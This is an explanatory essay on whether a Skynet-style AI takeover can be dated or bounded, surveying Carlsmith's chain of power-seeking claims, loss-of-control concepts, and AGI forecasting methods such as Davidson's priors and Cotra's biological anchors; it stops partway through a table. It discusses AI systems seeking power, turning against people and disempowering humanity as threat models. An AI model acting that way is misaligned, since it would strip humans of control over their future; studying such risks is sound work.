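# Whether a "Skynet" machine takeover can be dated or bounded without knowing what it would require

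## What a Skynet scenario is and what it means to date one

Skynet is the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow the name for a scenario in which people build an AI system that gains general intelligence and then takes control from them by force. Such a takeover is hard to date, or even to rule out before a given year, because researchers disagree about whether it still needs more computing power, better algorithms, physical machinery or something that nobody has yet identified.

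People still offer dates. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported in September that people in the AI industry think the technology could exterminate humanity within the decade. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive as soon as the following year. People still use the film's name for the whole debate, as in the title of Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026). Specific accounts of what would happen are less common than dates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, wrote of the ways AI might end humanity that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (ABC News, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026).

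The film gives specific dates and times for its scenario. The company Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet to run the strategic defences of the United States. Congress funds it, and on August 4, 1997 it goes online and takes over decisions that officers used to make. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, which nobody had intended. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires nuclear missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack on the United States, and most of humanity dies in the war. The survivors fight its machines until they destroy its defence grid in 2029.

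### Three events under one name

That story joins three events that a forecaster has to keep separate. First, people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ and the date depends on which one is used. Second, the AGI turns against people. Third, it takes over, meaning that it gains lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. In the film, Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks on the same August morning. It never gains lasting control, because it loses after dominating a ruined world for about thirty years.

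Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cut the chain more finely, into six claims about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for them.
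2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with high-impact results (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
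6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% by May 2022. Because each claim is conditional on the earlier ones, the overall figure is the product of six probabilities, and a person can be almost sure of the first claim while doubting the last. To use invented numbers for the three-event version, suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, a 25% chance of turning on people if it arrives, and a 20% chance of winning if it turns. That person should put the chance of the full sequence at 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 4%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises, lists the timing of the relevant AI among the preconditions and treats misaligned goals, power-seeking and human disempowerment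 as separate claims that need their own evidence.

The middle event differs in kind from the other two. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". It distinguishes a system's ability to undermine control from its propensity, which is how often and why it uses that ability against its developers' wishes. A forecaster might extrapolate ability from past progress, but propensity depends on the goals a system ends up with, and more computing power does not shift it in any obvious direction. The document also counts cases in which people passively hand over control. Those fall outside the Skynet story, though they could have the same outcome.

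So a date for AGI is not a date for takeover, even for someone who thinks takeover likely, because an interval of unknown length separates the two. A similar interval already causes confusion in ordinary AI forecasting. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide deployment and from the point at which society measurably changes. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, but Sarma and colleagues caution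 against applying that figure to AI, since software spreads almost at once and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment. The interval between AGI and takeover could be as short as a morning, as in the film, or takeover might never happen.

The film also shortens the interval by having Cyberdyne's customers connect Skynet to the nuclear arsenal before it becomes self-aware. According to ABC News, RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that safeguards in the command systems then prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if militaries put AI models into the chain of decision or if models gained unauthorised access. A date for AGI does not settle whether or when either would happen.

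### Deliberate and unplanned AGI

Cyberdyne set out to build a defence system and created general intelligence by accident. Real AGI might instead be built deliberately, by people who aim for it and test whether they have reached it. It might also emerge unplanned in a system made for another purpose, or in a set of connected systems that nobody designed as a whole.

OpenAI is open about its interest in AGI. Its stated mission, which Sarma and colleagues quote, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that call for extra protection when a model shows particular dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues stress that these triggers concern specific capabilities and not a threshold of general intelligence. A company can therefore aim at AGI and test its models constantly without having a test that would show it had built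 AGI.

How well the builders understand what they are making depends on the route they take. *Rise of the Machines* (Terrile, 2019), a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, contrasts two routes. On the engineering route, scientists map a living brain in enough detail to work out how its parts function together, then copy it. Terrile thought that mapping the individual connections between neurons might take a decade or two. On the discovery route, a computer generates many random variations on a design, keeps the ones that perform best and varies those again over many generations, much as evolution did. Nobody has to understand the resulting design. Terrile guessed that this route would also probably take less than a decade or two, but called the timing uncertain because the search is random, and said it could be surprisingly short.

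Both routes are deliberate, since somebody is trying to reach AGI in each. But a team copying a brain can use its plan to estimate, at least roughly, how much work remains, while a team that is searching cannot. Developing today's AI models is closer to searching in this respect. Developers train the models on data, automatically adjusting enormous numbers of internal settings, and find out much of what they can do by testing them afterwards.

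Terrile considered whether AGI that nobody was looking for could assemble itself from components linked through the web, and judged this extremely unlikely because the adaptive hardware and software of the time were far less complex than the brain. That argument weakens as hardware and software approach the brain's complexity. Terrile also included self-awareness in the definition of AGI, as the films do, but knew of no definitive way to measure it. Most definitions used in forecasting require only performance, which people can at least try to test.

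The distinction matters for dating because an outsider can track a deliberate project's budgets, targets and test scores and extrapolate from them. An unplanned awakening provides no such record, so dating one requires knowing which property of a system produces general intelligence and how much of that property is enough.

### Forecasts and bounds

There are four kinds of answer to the question "When will it happen?" The first is a point forecast, which names a single date, as when a courier promises a parcel on Tuesday. The second is a probability distribution, which spreads belief over many dates. A home insurer, for example, estimates the chance that a given house will burn next year, the year after, and so on. Most houses never burn, so the insurer assigns most of the probability to "never". A distribution for a machine takeover must also include the possibility that it never happens.

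A lower bound is a date before which the event cannot happen. Bread that goes into the oven at noon and needs forty minutes will not be ready before 12:40. An upper bound is a date by which the event must have happened. A candle lit at six in the evening with eight hours of wax will be out by two. The bound still holds if a draft blows the candle out sooner.

A bound is less precise than a point forecast, but it takes less knowledge to make. A baker can give the earliest time a loaf will be ready without knowing when anyone will remember to open the oven. We can put an upper bound on how long a candle will burn only because candles always go out. An upper bound on when AGI will arrive has to assume that AGI is possible and that people keep working towards it, and an upper bound on takeover would require someone to show that takeover is inevitable. Forecasters also use "bound" more loosely,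 for instance for the year by which they put the chance of the event at a few per cent. A lower bound of this kind can fail even when the reasoning behind it was sound, because an event with a 3% chance does sometimes occur.

Many published dates are less definite than they look. Croxton's phrase "may arrive as soon as next year" describes the early end of a range of possible dates, and a person could accept it while thinking 2045 far more likely. Carlsmith gives the probability that something will have happened by 2070, without estimating in which year. Carlsmith chose that deadline so that readers would keep in mind that they, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

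In the Skynet scenario the three events come in a fixed order, and the takeover cannot come before AGI. Any true lower bound on the date of AGI is therefore also a lower bound on the date of the takeover. An upper bound on AGI does not limit the takeover in the same way, because AGI could be certain by 2060 and the takeover could still never happen. Outside the strict Skynet scenario, even the lower bound may not hold, because Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities may appear before AGI, however AGI is defined.

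### Supply and requirement

Much of the argument about dates fits a simple model. The event requires a certain amount of something, the world's supply of it grows, and the event happens when the supply first reaches the required amount.

Suppose that the supply is 100 units today and doubles every year. If the requirement is 800 units, the event comes in three years. If it is 100,000 units, the event comes in just under ten. If it is 80 units, the event should have happened already. The supply and its growth are the same in all three cases, and the answer runs from the past to the middle of the next decade. Knowing the requirement alone does not help either: with 100 units today and a requirement of 800, growth of 10% a year puts the event about twenty-two years away, against three years if the supply doubles annually. For steady growth the rule is

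years to wait = log(requirement ÷ present supply) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

and without a requirement there is nothing to put into the first bracket.

The model is crude. A real requirement may have several parts, and the event can't happen until the last of them is met. Better algorithms can reduce the amount of computing needed while the supply rises. Supply can also stall, for example if investors lose patience. And the model fits building AGI, and perhaps winning a conflict, much better than it fits the step between them, which depends on what an AI system is inclined to do.

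Sarma and colleagues describe a family of forecasting models that project when available computing power will match some anchor, typically an estimate of the computing done by a human brain. The growth in computing power can be measured. The amount used to train leading AI models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, though people can dispute whether that will continue. The anchor is far less certain, because estimates of the brain's computing differ by orders of magnitude depending on what is measured and how. At these growth rates, each factor of ten moves the date by about fifteen to twenty months. Sarma and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that these models assume a link between matching the brain's computing and having AGI without demonstrating it. If that link fails, a better estimate of the brain's computing will not make the projected date reliable.

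Terrile put the brain at around 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations) per second. The fastest supercomputer on his list, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, managed about 143 times that, and he cited an estimate of more than 10<sup>20</sup> for all the world's computers together, enough for 100,000 brains. If raw computing power were the only requirement, the world already had enough in 2019. Terrile agreed that the hardware was sufficient but declined to offer a timeline for living alongside AGI. He thought the right architecture, the way the parts of a mind connect, was still missing, and he had no number for that.

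## The view that without criteria no date can be ruled out

Terrile had figures for the hardware and none for the architecture, so he gave no date. From the same gap a person can argue that nobody is able to rule out any date at all, for AGI or for a takeover that depends on it:

1. A Skynet takeover cannot happen before AGI exists, and AGI cannot exist until certain conditions hold.
2. Nobody has an agreed account of those conditions, either of what they are or of how much of each AGI would take.
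3. The only way to work out when the conditions will hold is to compare them with what the world has now and how fast that is growing.
4. So nobody can work out the date.
5. So nobody can rule out any date. AGI might come next month, in 500 years or never, and the takeover with it.

The argument would be weak if AI researchers knew what AGI requires and lacked only the amount. A builder who knows that a wall takes bricks, but not how many, can guess at 2,000 to 5,000 and plan for either, while someone who doesn't know what a wall is made of cannot even guess. The argument is strongest if AI researchers are like the second person, and Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, maintains that they are. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who explained the new intelligence tests to magazine readers in 1923 and admitted that "intelligence is what the tests test". Examiners could score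 the tests without being able to say what they were scoring. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about seventy expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. Brock objects that people who speak of more or less intelligence have never shown that it comes in amounts. If it doesn't, nobody can compare the amount that AGI requires with the amount that machines have.

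A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by asking when an AI will first pass a given exam, which doesn't require supposing that intelligence is a quantity. But somebody still has to decide whether passing amounts to AGI, and without an agreed test even dates in the past are open to dispute. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, published in January 2026, the novelist Robin Sloan announced that AGI had already arrived and that nobody would ever know exactly when, since people could argue over which company's model crossed the line first. Someone who thinks Sloan is wrong might still agree with him about everything the models can do. More evidence about the models has not ended such arguments. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reviewed the year's evidence and found that nothing had clearly settled the main disputes between people who expect AGI soon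 and people who do not.

### Apollo with an unknown distance

In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans compared the effort to build AGI with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets, and they knew how far the rocket had to go. They could model the pressures in a combustion chamber and work out what would happen if they made the rocket 25% bigger. Evans argued that the builders of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no comparable theory and do not know why the models work so well, how big they can get or how far they are from AGI. He added that the models seem to be getting close and might well get there.

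Newton's case shows how knowing a requirement can rule out early dates. He knew roughly how far away the moon was, and he understood that a projectile would need enormous speed to leave the Earth. It would need about eleven kilometres a second, and the cannons of his day managed a few hundred metres a second. Newton could have said that no gun of his age, or of the next generation, would reach the moon. He could not have predicted that people would land there in 1969, because he knew nothing of liquid fuel or of the Cold War budgets that would pay for the trip. On Evans's account, people who forecast AGI cannot even rule out early dates.

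Evans considered the reply that AI is at an empirical stage, as physics was when Galileo made observations that Newton later explained, and that engineers can watch a rocket climb before they have a theory of rockets. He answered that "we don't know how far away the moon is", so nobody can put people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line to the point where they meet. Researchers have since drawn similar charts, based on the length of tasks AI completes. These charts overcome Evans's objection only if completing long tasks is what AGI requires.

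Evans was just as doubtful about surveying experts. A survey can produce an accurate average of what AI scientists feel, but if each of them is guessing, the average is a guess too. He compared such surveys to polling theologians about the nature of God, and to bundling risky mortgages in the hope of making a safe bond.

Evans has since restated the point about unknown limits and then moved away from AGI. In the slide presentation *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) said that with personal computers, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits of what could happen the following year, whereas nobody knows how much better language models could get. He contrasted a remark by Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, that the race to AGI was on with one by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, that AGI needed "multiple further breakthroughs". The spring edition the next year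 (Evans, 2026), which has the same title, does not mention AGI. It covers investment, software and jobs, and near the end Evans tells businesses to "presume radical uncertainty" when deciding what to do with AI.

### One known factor out of three

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover since the early 2000s and co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that even a very good forecast of computing power does not show when human-level AI will arrive. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that AI would match people around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

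Yudkowsky traced the failure to three factors behind the date of AGI. One is the computing power available at each moment, which people can measure and which has grown steadily. Another is the progress of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to put a number on. The last is the amount of computing power that AGI would take at any given level of knowledge, and about this, Yudkowsky thought, people know almost nothing. In symbols, let C(t) be the computing power available at time t, K(t) the state of knowledge at that time, and R(K) the computing power that AGI requires when people know K. AGI becomes possible at the first time t for which

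C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec had a good graph of C. He had no graph of K, and he treated R as a fixed number.

Suppose, for illustration, that computing power grows tenfold every two years and that AGI built with current methods would need a million times today's computing power. If methods don't improve, AGI becomes possible in twelve years. If someone finds a method this week that cuts the requirement a thousandfold, the wait falls to six years. If the method cuts it a millionfold, AGI is possible this week. If current methods actually need a million times more computing power than supposed, and no better ones are found, the wait is twenty-four years. Computing power grows at the same rate in all four cases. Someone who tracks only that growth therefore cannot rule out AGI next year, because the missing ingredient might be an idea, and the growth of computing power doesn't show when an idea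 will arrive.

Yudkowsky made the same point with a joke based on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His "Moore's Law of Mad Science" is that the minimum IQ a person needs to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if we knew this was exactly true, we couldn't work out a date without knowing today's minimum. We would have good reason to worry, because the danger would grow every year, but we couldn't use the law to predict when the danger would become an emergency.

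Yudkowsky stops short of concluding that nothing limits the date. Arguing against estimates of AGI's date that start from biology, he claimed with great confidence that someone who understood minds well enough could build one as capable as a person's with less computing power than the brain uses. That is a claim about R(K) when K is high. He also thought that the eventual arrival of AGI was one of the rare predictable facts about the future, because people keep working on the problem and making progress, and human brains prove that it can be solved. But he thought people can almost never predict the timing until a couple of years beforehand, and often not even then. For example, people foresaw powered flight and nuclear weapons without foreseeing that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

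### Whether anyone can predict an invention

An older and more general reason to doubt dated predictions of new technology comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods, because history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow, since knowing it would mean it had already been discovered. Popper was attacking theories of inevitable historical development, above all Marxism. He held that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, so an economist can still predict what will happen to prices under stated conditions.

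In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept. He illustrated this with an example that he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then stops in dismay, because he has just invented the wheel and nobody else will now do so.

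The first speaker could instead have predicted that within ten years somebody will find a way for one person to move a load that six people now have to drag. His companion would understand him, and ten years later they could check whether he had been right, even if neither of them had invented anything. This prediction specifies what the device will do but not how it will work. Most definitions of AGI likewise describe the tasks it could do as well as a person. MacIntyre's argument therefore does not apply to the claim that somebody will build AGI, but it does apply to a claim about how AGI will work, if the answer involves a concept that nobody has yet formed.

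The force of Popper's argument against predictions of the date depends on whether AGI still needs new ideas, and people in the field disagree about that. To say "within ten years", a forecaster needs some idea of how much work is left. Popper's argument is no obstacle to a schedule if that work is making more of something people already know how to make, such as data centres, because the concept already exists. But if a discovery is still needed, knowing how far off it is means knowing something about its content. Anyone who agrees with Hassabis that multiple further breakthroughs are needed therefore has to take Popper seriously, while anyone who thinks present methods need only more computing power can largely ignore him.

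It is partly predictable how many discoveries will be made, even when no one knows what they will be. A patent office, for example, can forecast how many applications it will receive next year. A forecaster could similarly estimate how long the missing breakthroughs will take from how often comparable ones have come in the past, but would also need to know how many are missing. Evans wrote that those who doubt that language models will be enough think AGI needs "an unknown number of unknown further breakthroughs".

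Someone can predict an invention without being able to date it, as happened with the atomic bomb. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls the warning that the physicist Leo Szilard drafted for the American government in 1939. Szilard had been the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, but he could not have said that the first weapon would be ready for testing in six years, though that would have been valuable to know.

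The letter, which Albert Einstein signed, described a chain reaction in uranium as almost certain in the immediate future, and physicists in Chicago produced one in December 1942. It described bombs as much less certain and said they might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. The United States tested one in July 1945 and dropped two from aircraft in August. Szilard's warning was worth heeding even though he gave a rough time only for the step he understood best, not for the weapon, and one of his guesses about the weapon's design was wrong.

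Szilard and other physicists could calculate how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus released, so they knew why a bomb would be powerful before anyone had built one. People who warn about AGI have no such calculation, and Evans objects to comparisons with fission on these grounds. He argues that if AGI were like fission, we would know what to expect, but we have only software that might or might not turn into AGI, and nobody knows what properties it would then have. Szilard's example shows that a person can reasonably predict an invention without a date, but it gives less support to a prediction of what AGI would do to us.

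### What follows from a missing requirement

If the only way to calculate a date is to compare requirement with supply, and nobody knows the requirement, then nobody can calculate the date. Without further premises, this argument doesn't show that every date is equally likely or that no bound exists, though people often take it to support both conclusions.

Moving from ignorance to equal likelihood requires the principle of indifference, the rule that a person with no reason to prefer one possibility to another should give them equal probability. The rule is notorious because its results depend on how we list the possibilities. Suppose we know only that AGI requires between one and a million times the computing power that exists now, and that the supply grows tenfold every eighteen months, so that it passes the top of the range in nine years. Anna and Ben can each say that they assume nothing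 beyond the range. Anna spreads her belief evenly over the orders of magnitude, so that a requirement between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Ben spreads his evenly over the amounts themselves, so that a requirement between 1 and 1,000 is as likely as one between 500,000 and 501,000. In four and a half years, when the supply has grown a thousandfold, the chance that AGI will have arrived is 50% by Anna's method and 0.1% by Ben's.

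Only Anna's method makes every year equally likely, and it does so only because the supply grows at a steady rate and the range has a top. The range needs a top because infinitely many years cannot all have the same probability. Their probabilities must add up to one, but the total would be zero if each were zero and infinite if each were more than zero. Saying that every date is equally likely therefore implies a last possible date, which contradicts the claim that no bound exists.

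The claim that no bound exists is hard to defend, because AGI has requirements whether or not anyone knows them, and it cannot arrive before they are met. The argument can show at most that nobody is able to state an earliest possible date. Even that conclusion depends on the premise that people who lack a full account of the requirements also lack any useful partial knowledge of them, which is usually false in ordinary life. Someone who finds a locked chest may not know its weight, but if one strong person cannot move it and two movers once carried it, its weight lies between two limits. The human brain is the obvious candidate for setting a similar limit on what AGI requires, since it is a working example of general intelligence that runs on a limited amount of energy and matter. Whether it does set a limit is a matter for evidence, and the premises listed above do not settle it.

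The argument is stronger against upper bounds, which hold only if the event is certain to happen. Evans observes that AGI appears to break no law of physics, but this is far from showing that the event is certain.

"Rule out" is ambiguous. If it means proving that something is impossible, then nobody can rule out any date, but the same is true of an undetected asteroid hitting next Tuesday, which we ignore when making plans. If it means giving a date so little probability that we can ignore it, then the argument also needs the premise that, without a known requirement, no probability is better than any other. Few people behave as though they believe this. Someone who says that no date can be excluded will normally still refuse an even bet that AGI will first arrive next Tuesday, and so must think some dates less likely than others.

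We can admit to great ignorance and still give probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord reviewed the best-known forecasts and, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, settled on an 80% range for AGI of three to a hundred years. This range is consistent with most of what Evans says about our ignorance, but it leaves only a 20% chance for all dates outside it, including never. It is too wide to help much in choosing a year, but it is a reason to prepare for both early and late arrival.

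### Opposite advice from the same ignorance

Evans and Yudkowsky agree that nobody knows when AGI will come, but they draw opposite lessons from this. Evans expected that, by default, language models would become "just" more software and more automation, as earlier waves of AI had. They would cause pain and scandals, as automation always has, and life would go on. He described this as the answer he preferred. In 2026 he told audiences that the answer to every question about AI is either that no one knows or that we should look at what happened the last time everything changed. The second answer assumes that AI is the same kind of change as the personal computer, the web and the smartphone, and our ignorance of what AGI requires does not support that assumption. Evans had warned that experts' past mistakes do not show that they are wrong now, though he thought those mistakes were a reason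 to hesitate. His expectation that this wave of AI will end as the others did relies on the past in much the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that not knowing when AI is coming is different from knowing that it is a long way off. They cite a 1903 *New York Times* article that put a working flying machine one to ten million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Dangerous AI might take another ten years, they say, or a breakthrough might come tomorrow. They suspect that nobody will know until it is too late for governments to respond. Yudkowsky has elsewhere summed this up by saying that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI, and on this view people who wait for a date before they act will never act.

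Yudkowsky and Soares's advice rests partly on ignorance of when AGI will arrive, but mainly on their claim to know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. Suppose that adequate precautions would take ten years to put in place, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within those ten years. Someone who thinks AGI would probably kill everyone has reason to start today, while someone who thinks it would be no more dangerous than the smartphone has no reason to start even if the chance is 90%. Evans disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what AGI would do, so a better forecast of its date would not bring them much closer to agreement.

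Conversely, people with very different dates can agree about what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Patel asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid AI progress, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not very important, because society needs a sensible plan in either case.

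In a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the mistake of treating uncertainty as reassurance. Someone who commits it reasons that the future of AI is completely uncertain, and that it will therefore be fine. That uncertainty is as compatible with disaster as with safety, so the conclusion must rest on something else, usually a feeling that things normally turn out all right.

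Alexander returned to the fallacy in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which re-examines a well-known forecast that had centred on the 2050s. Many critics had concluded that because the forecast could be wrong, they could go on expecting nothing unusual. It was wrong, but when an analyst put more recent figures into a later version of the model, it gave an earlier date, 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what AI had done over eighteen months and found that most people, including superforecasters and AI experts, had expected slower progress. The next error may not be in the same direction, but these cases make it hard to argue that correcting a forecast always pushes the date further away.

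Evans does not quite commit the fallacy, because he expects ordinary automation on the basis of precedent, not because the future is uncertain. The fallacy better describes a reader who feels relieved to hear that no date can be ruled out, even though next year is one of those dates. The opposite inference, from "it could be next year" to "it will probably be soon", is no better. Alexander responds to the uncertainty by seeking information from any source, including forecasts he knows contain errors, and letting each one shift his opinion a little.

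## The view that an unknown requirement can still be bounded

Some evidence about when AGI might arrive is available even to people who don't know what it requires. Researchers have been trying to build it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and by most definitions nobody has yet succeeded. Evolution produced general intelligence at least once, in a limited time and with a limited number of brains. Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, used these facts to estimate when AGI or something like it might arrive, without needing a theory of how it would work. Davidson based his estimate on the years of failure, and Cotra based hers on the biology.

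### Counting the years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone isolated since 1956 who receives one update a year on the resources spent on AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what this person should expect from future updates.

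The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating whether a run of identical results will continue when nothing else is known. Someone who has watched the sun rise N days in a row should put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises. The same rule can be applied to years without AGI. By 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance of another was 65/66. Multiplying the fractions for the next sixteen years gives about an 80% chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, and so about a 20% chance of AGI by then.

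Davidson thought this far too high. Laplace's rule starts from even odds, so someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have found those figures absurd. The rule's answer also depends on how we list the possibilities, which is the problem that divided Anna and Ben. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of AGI in the first decade from 91% to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%.

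Davidson kept Laplace's picture, in which every year is a fresh attempt with the same unknown chance of success, but he let the forecaster choose how likely the first attempt was to succeed. Call that chance 1/k. It is as if the forecaster had watched k imaginary years before 1956 and seen one success among them. After n real years of failure, the record shows one success in k + n years, so the chance for the next year is 1/(k + n). (Davidson's general formula has a further setting for how quickly failure lowers the estimate. It makes little difference within the range he found sensible, and this version sets it to 1.)

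The chance of another failure next year is then (k + n − 1)/(k + n). If that happens, the chance of failure in the year after is (k + n)/(k + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1) as the chance of m more failures in a row. Subtracting this from one gives

chance of AGI within m years = m ÷ (k + n + m − 1)

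Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. By 2026 the field had been going for seventy years, so n is 70, and for the next ten years the formula gives:

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI in the next ten years | Year by which AGI had even odds, judged from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10/179, or 5.6% | about 2055 |
| 1 in 300 | 10/379, or 2.6% | about 2255 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10/1,079, or 0.9% | about 2955 |

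All three forecasters have seen the same seventy years without AGI, but their answers differ sixfold because they started with different values of k. In effect, k is a guess at how much AGI requires, measured in years of effort instead of computing power or breakthroughs. Seventy years of failure do little to correct a bad guess. With k at 300, the chance of success in the first ten years was 3.2%, and after those seventy years the chance for the next ten is still 2.6%. Davidson concluded that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. He argued that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

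To choose k, Davidson looked at how long comparable undertakings had taken. One group covered ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. His eleven examples had a median completion time of 75 years. Another group covered developments that transformed work and society, which are rarer. From four such groups he chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. He called all the arguments fairly weak, but thought it would be hard to defend anything above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000. Over that wider range, the formula gives between 0.3% and 7.8% for the ten years from 2026.

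Counting calendar years gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore tried other definitions of an attempt, such as a given percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so these definitions put many more attempts before 2036 than counting years did. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He then averaged the versions, using weights he chose by intuition and setting aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036.

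One objection is that AI research accumulates, so it shouldn't be modelled as a series of identical attempts that could each produce AGI. The 1956 workshop, for example, had no real chance of success. Davidson tested this by modelling AGI as a sequence of steps that researchers have to complete in order. This model gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, as it should, but after a few decades its estimates were within a factor of two of the original model's. They end up close because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there may be only one.

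A more serious limitation is that Davidson's isolated forecaster never learns what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission made them too low. Astral Codex Ten put the range of current discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, mostly because of progress the isolated forecaster would not know about. The method is also nearly insensitive to how AGI is defined. Davidson admitted that the judgments behind k are so rough that they might not change if the target were slightly easier or harder to reach. The method can therefore be used without an agreed definition, but its estimate cannot be tied very closely to any particular event.

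Davidson's formula sets no earliest date for AGI, because the coming year always has some chance, and it sets no latest date. With k at 300, a forecaster in 2026 would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the next 369 years, and each further year without AGI would move that 50% date two years later. But the formula limits how much probability a person can reasonably give to a short period. Someone who accepts Davidson's widest range for k and has no other evidence cannot give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, or consider it as likely to arrive in 2027 as in the whole of the next century. This counters the claim that one probability is as good as another when the requirement is unknown, but the limits depend on a guess about k.

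### Borrowing the requirement from biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took on the requirement directly. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra associated it with a jump in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. It is not quite the same thing as AGI, though people often use forecasts of one as forecasts of the other. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, summarises her approach as treating computing power as a key bottleneck to progress. She asked how many operations it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and looked to biology for quantities that might be of a similar size. She called these anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right:

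| Anchor | Training takes about as much computing as | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human brain does between birth and age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | training a network about ten times larger than the brain on lessons lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
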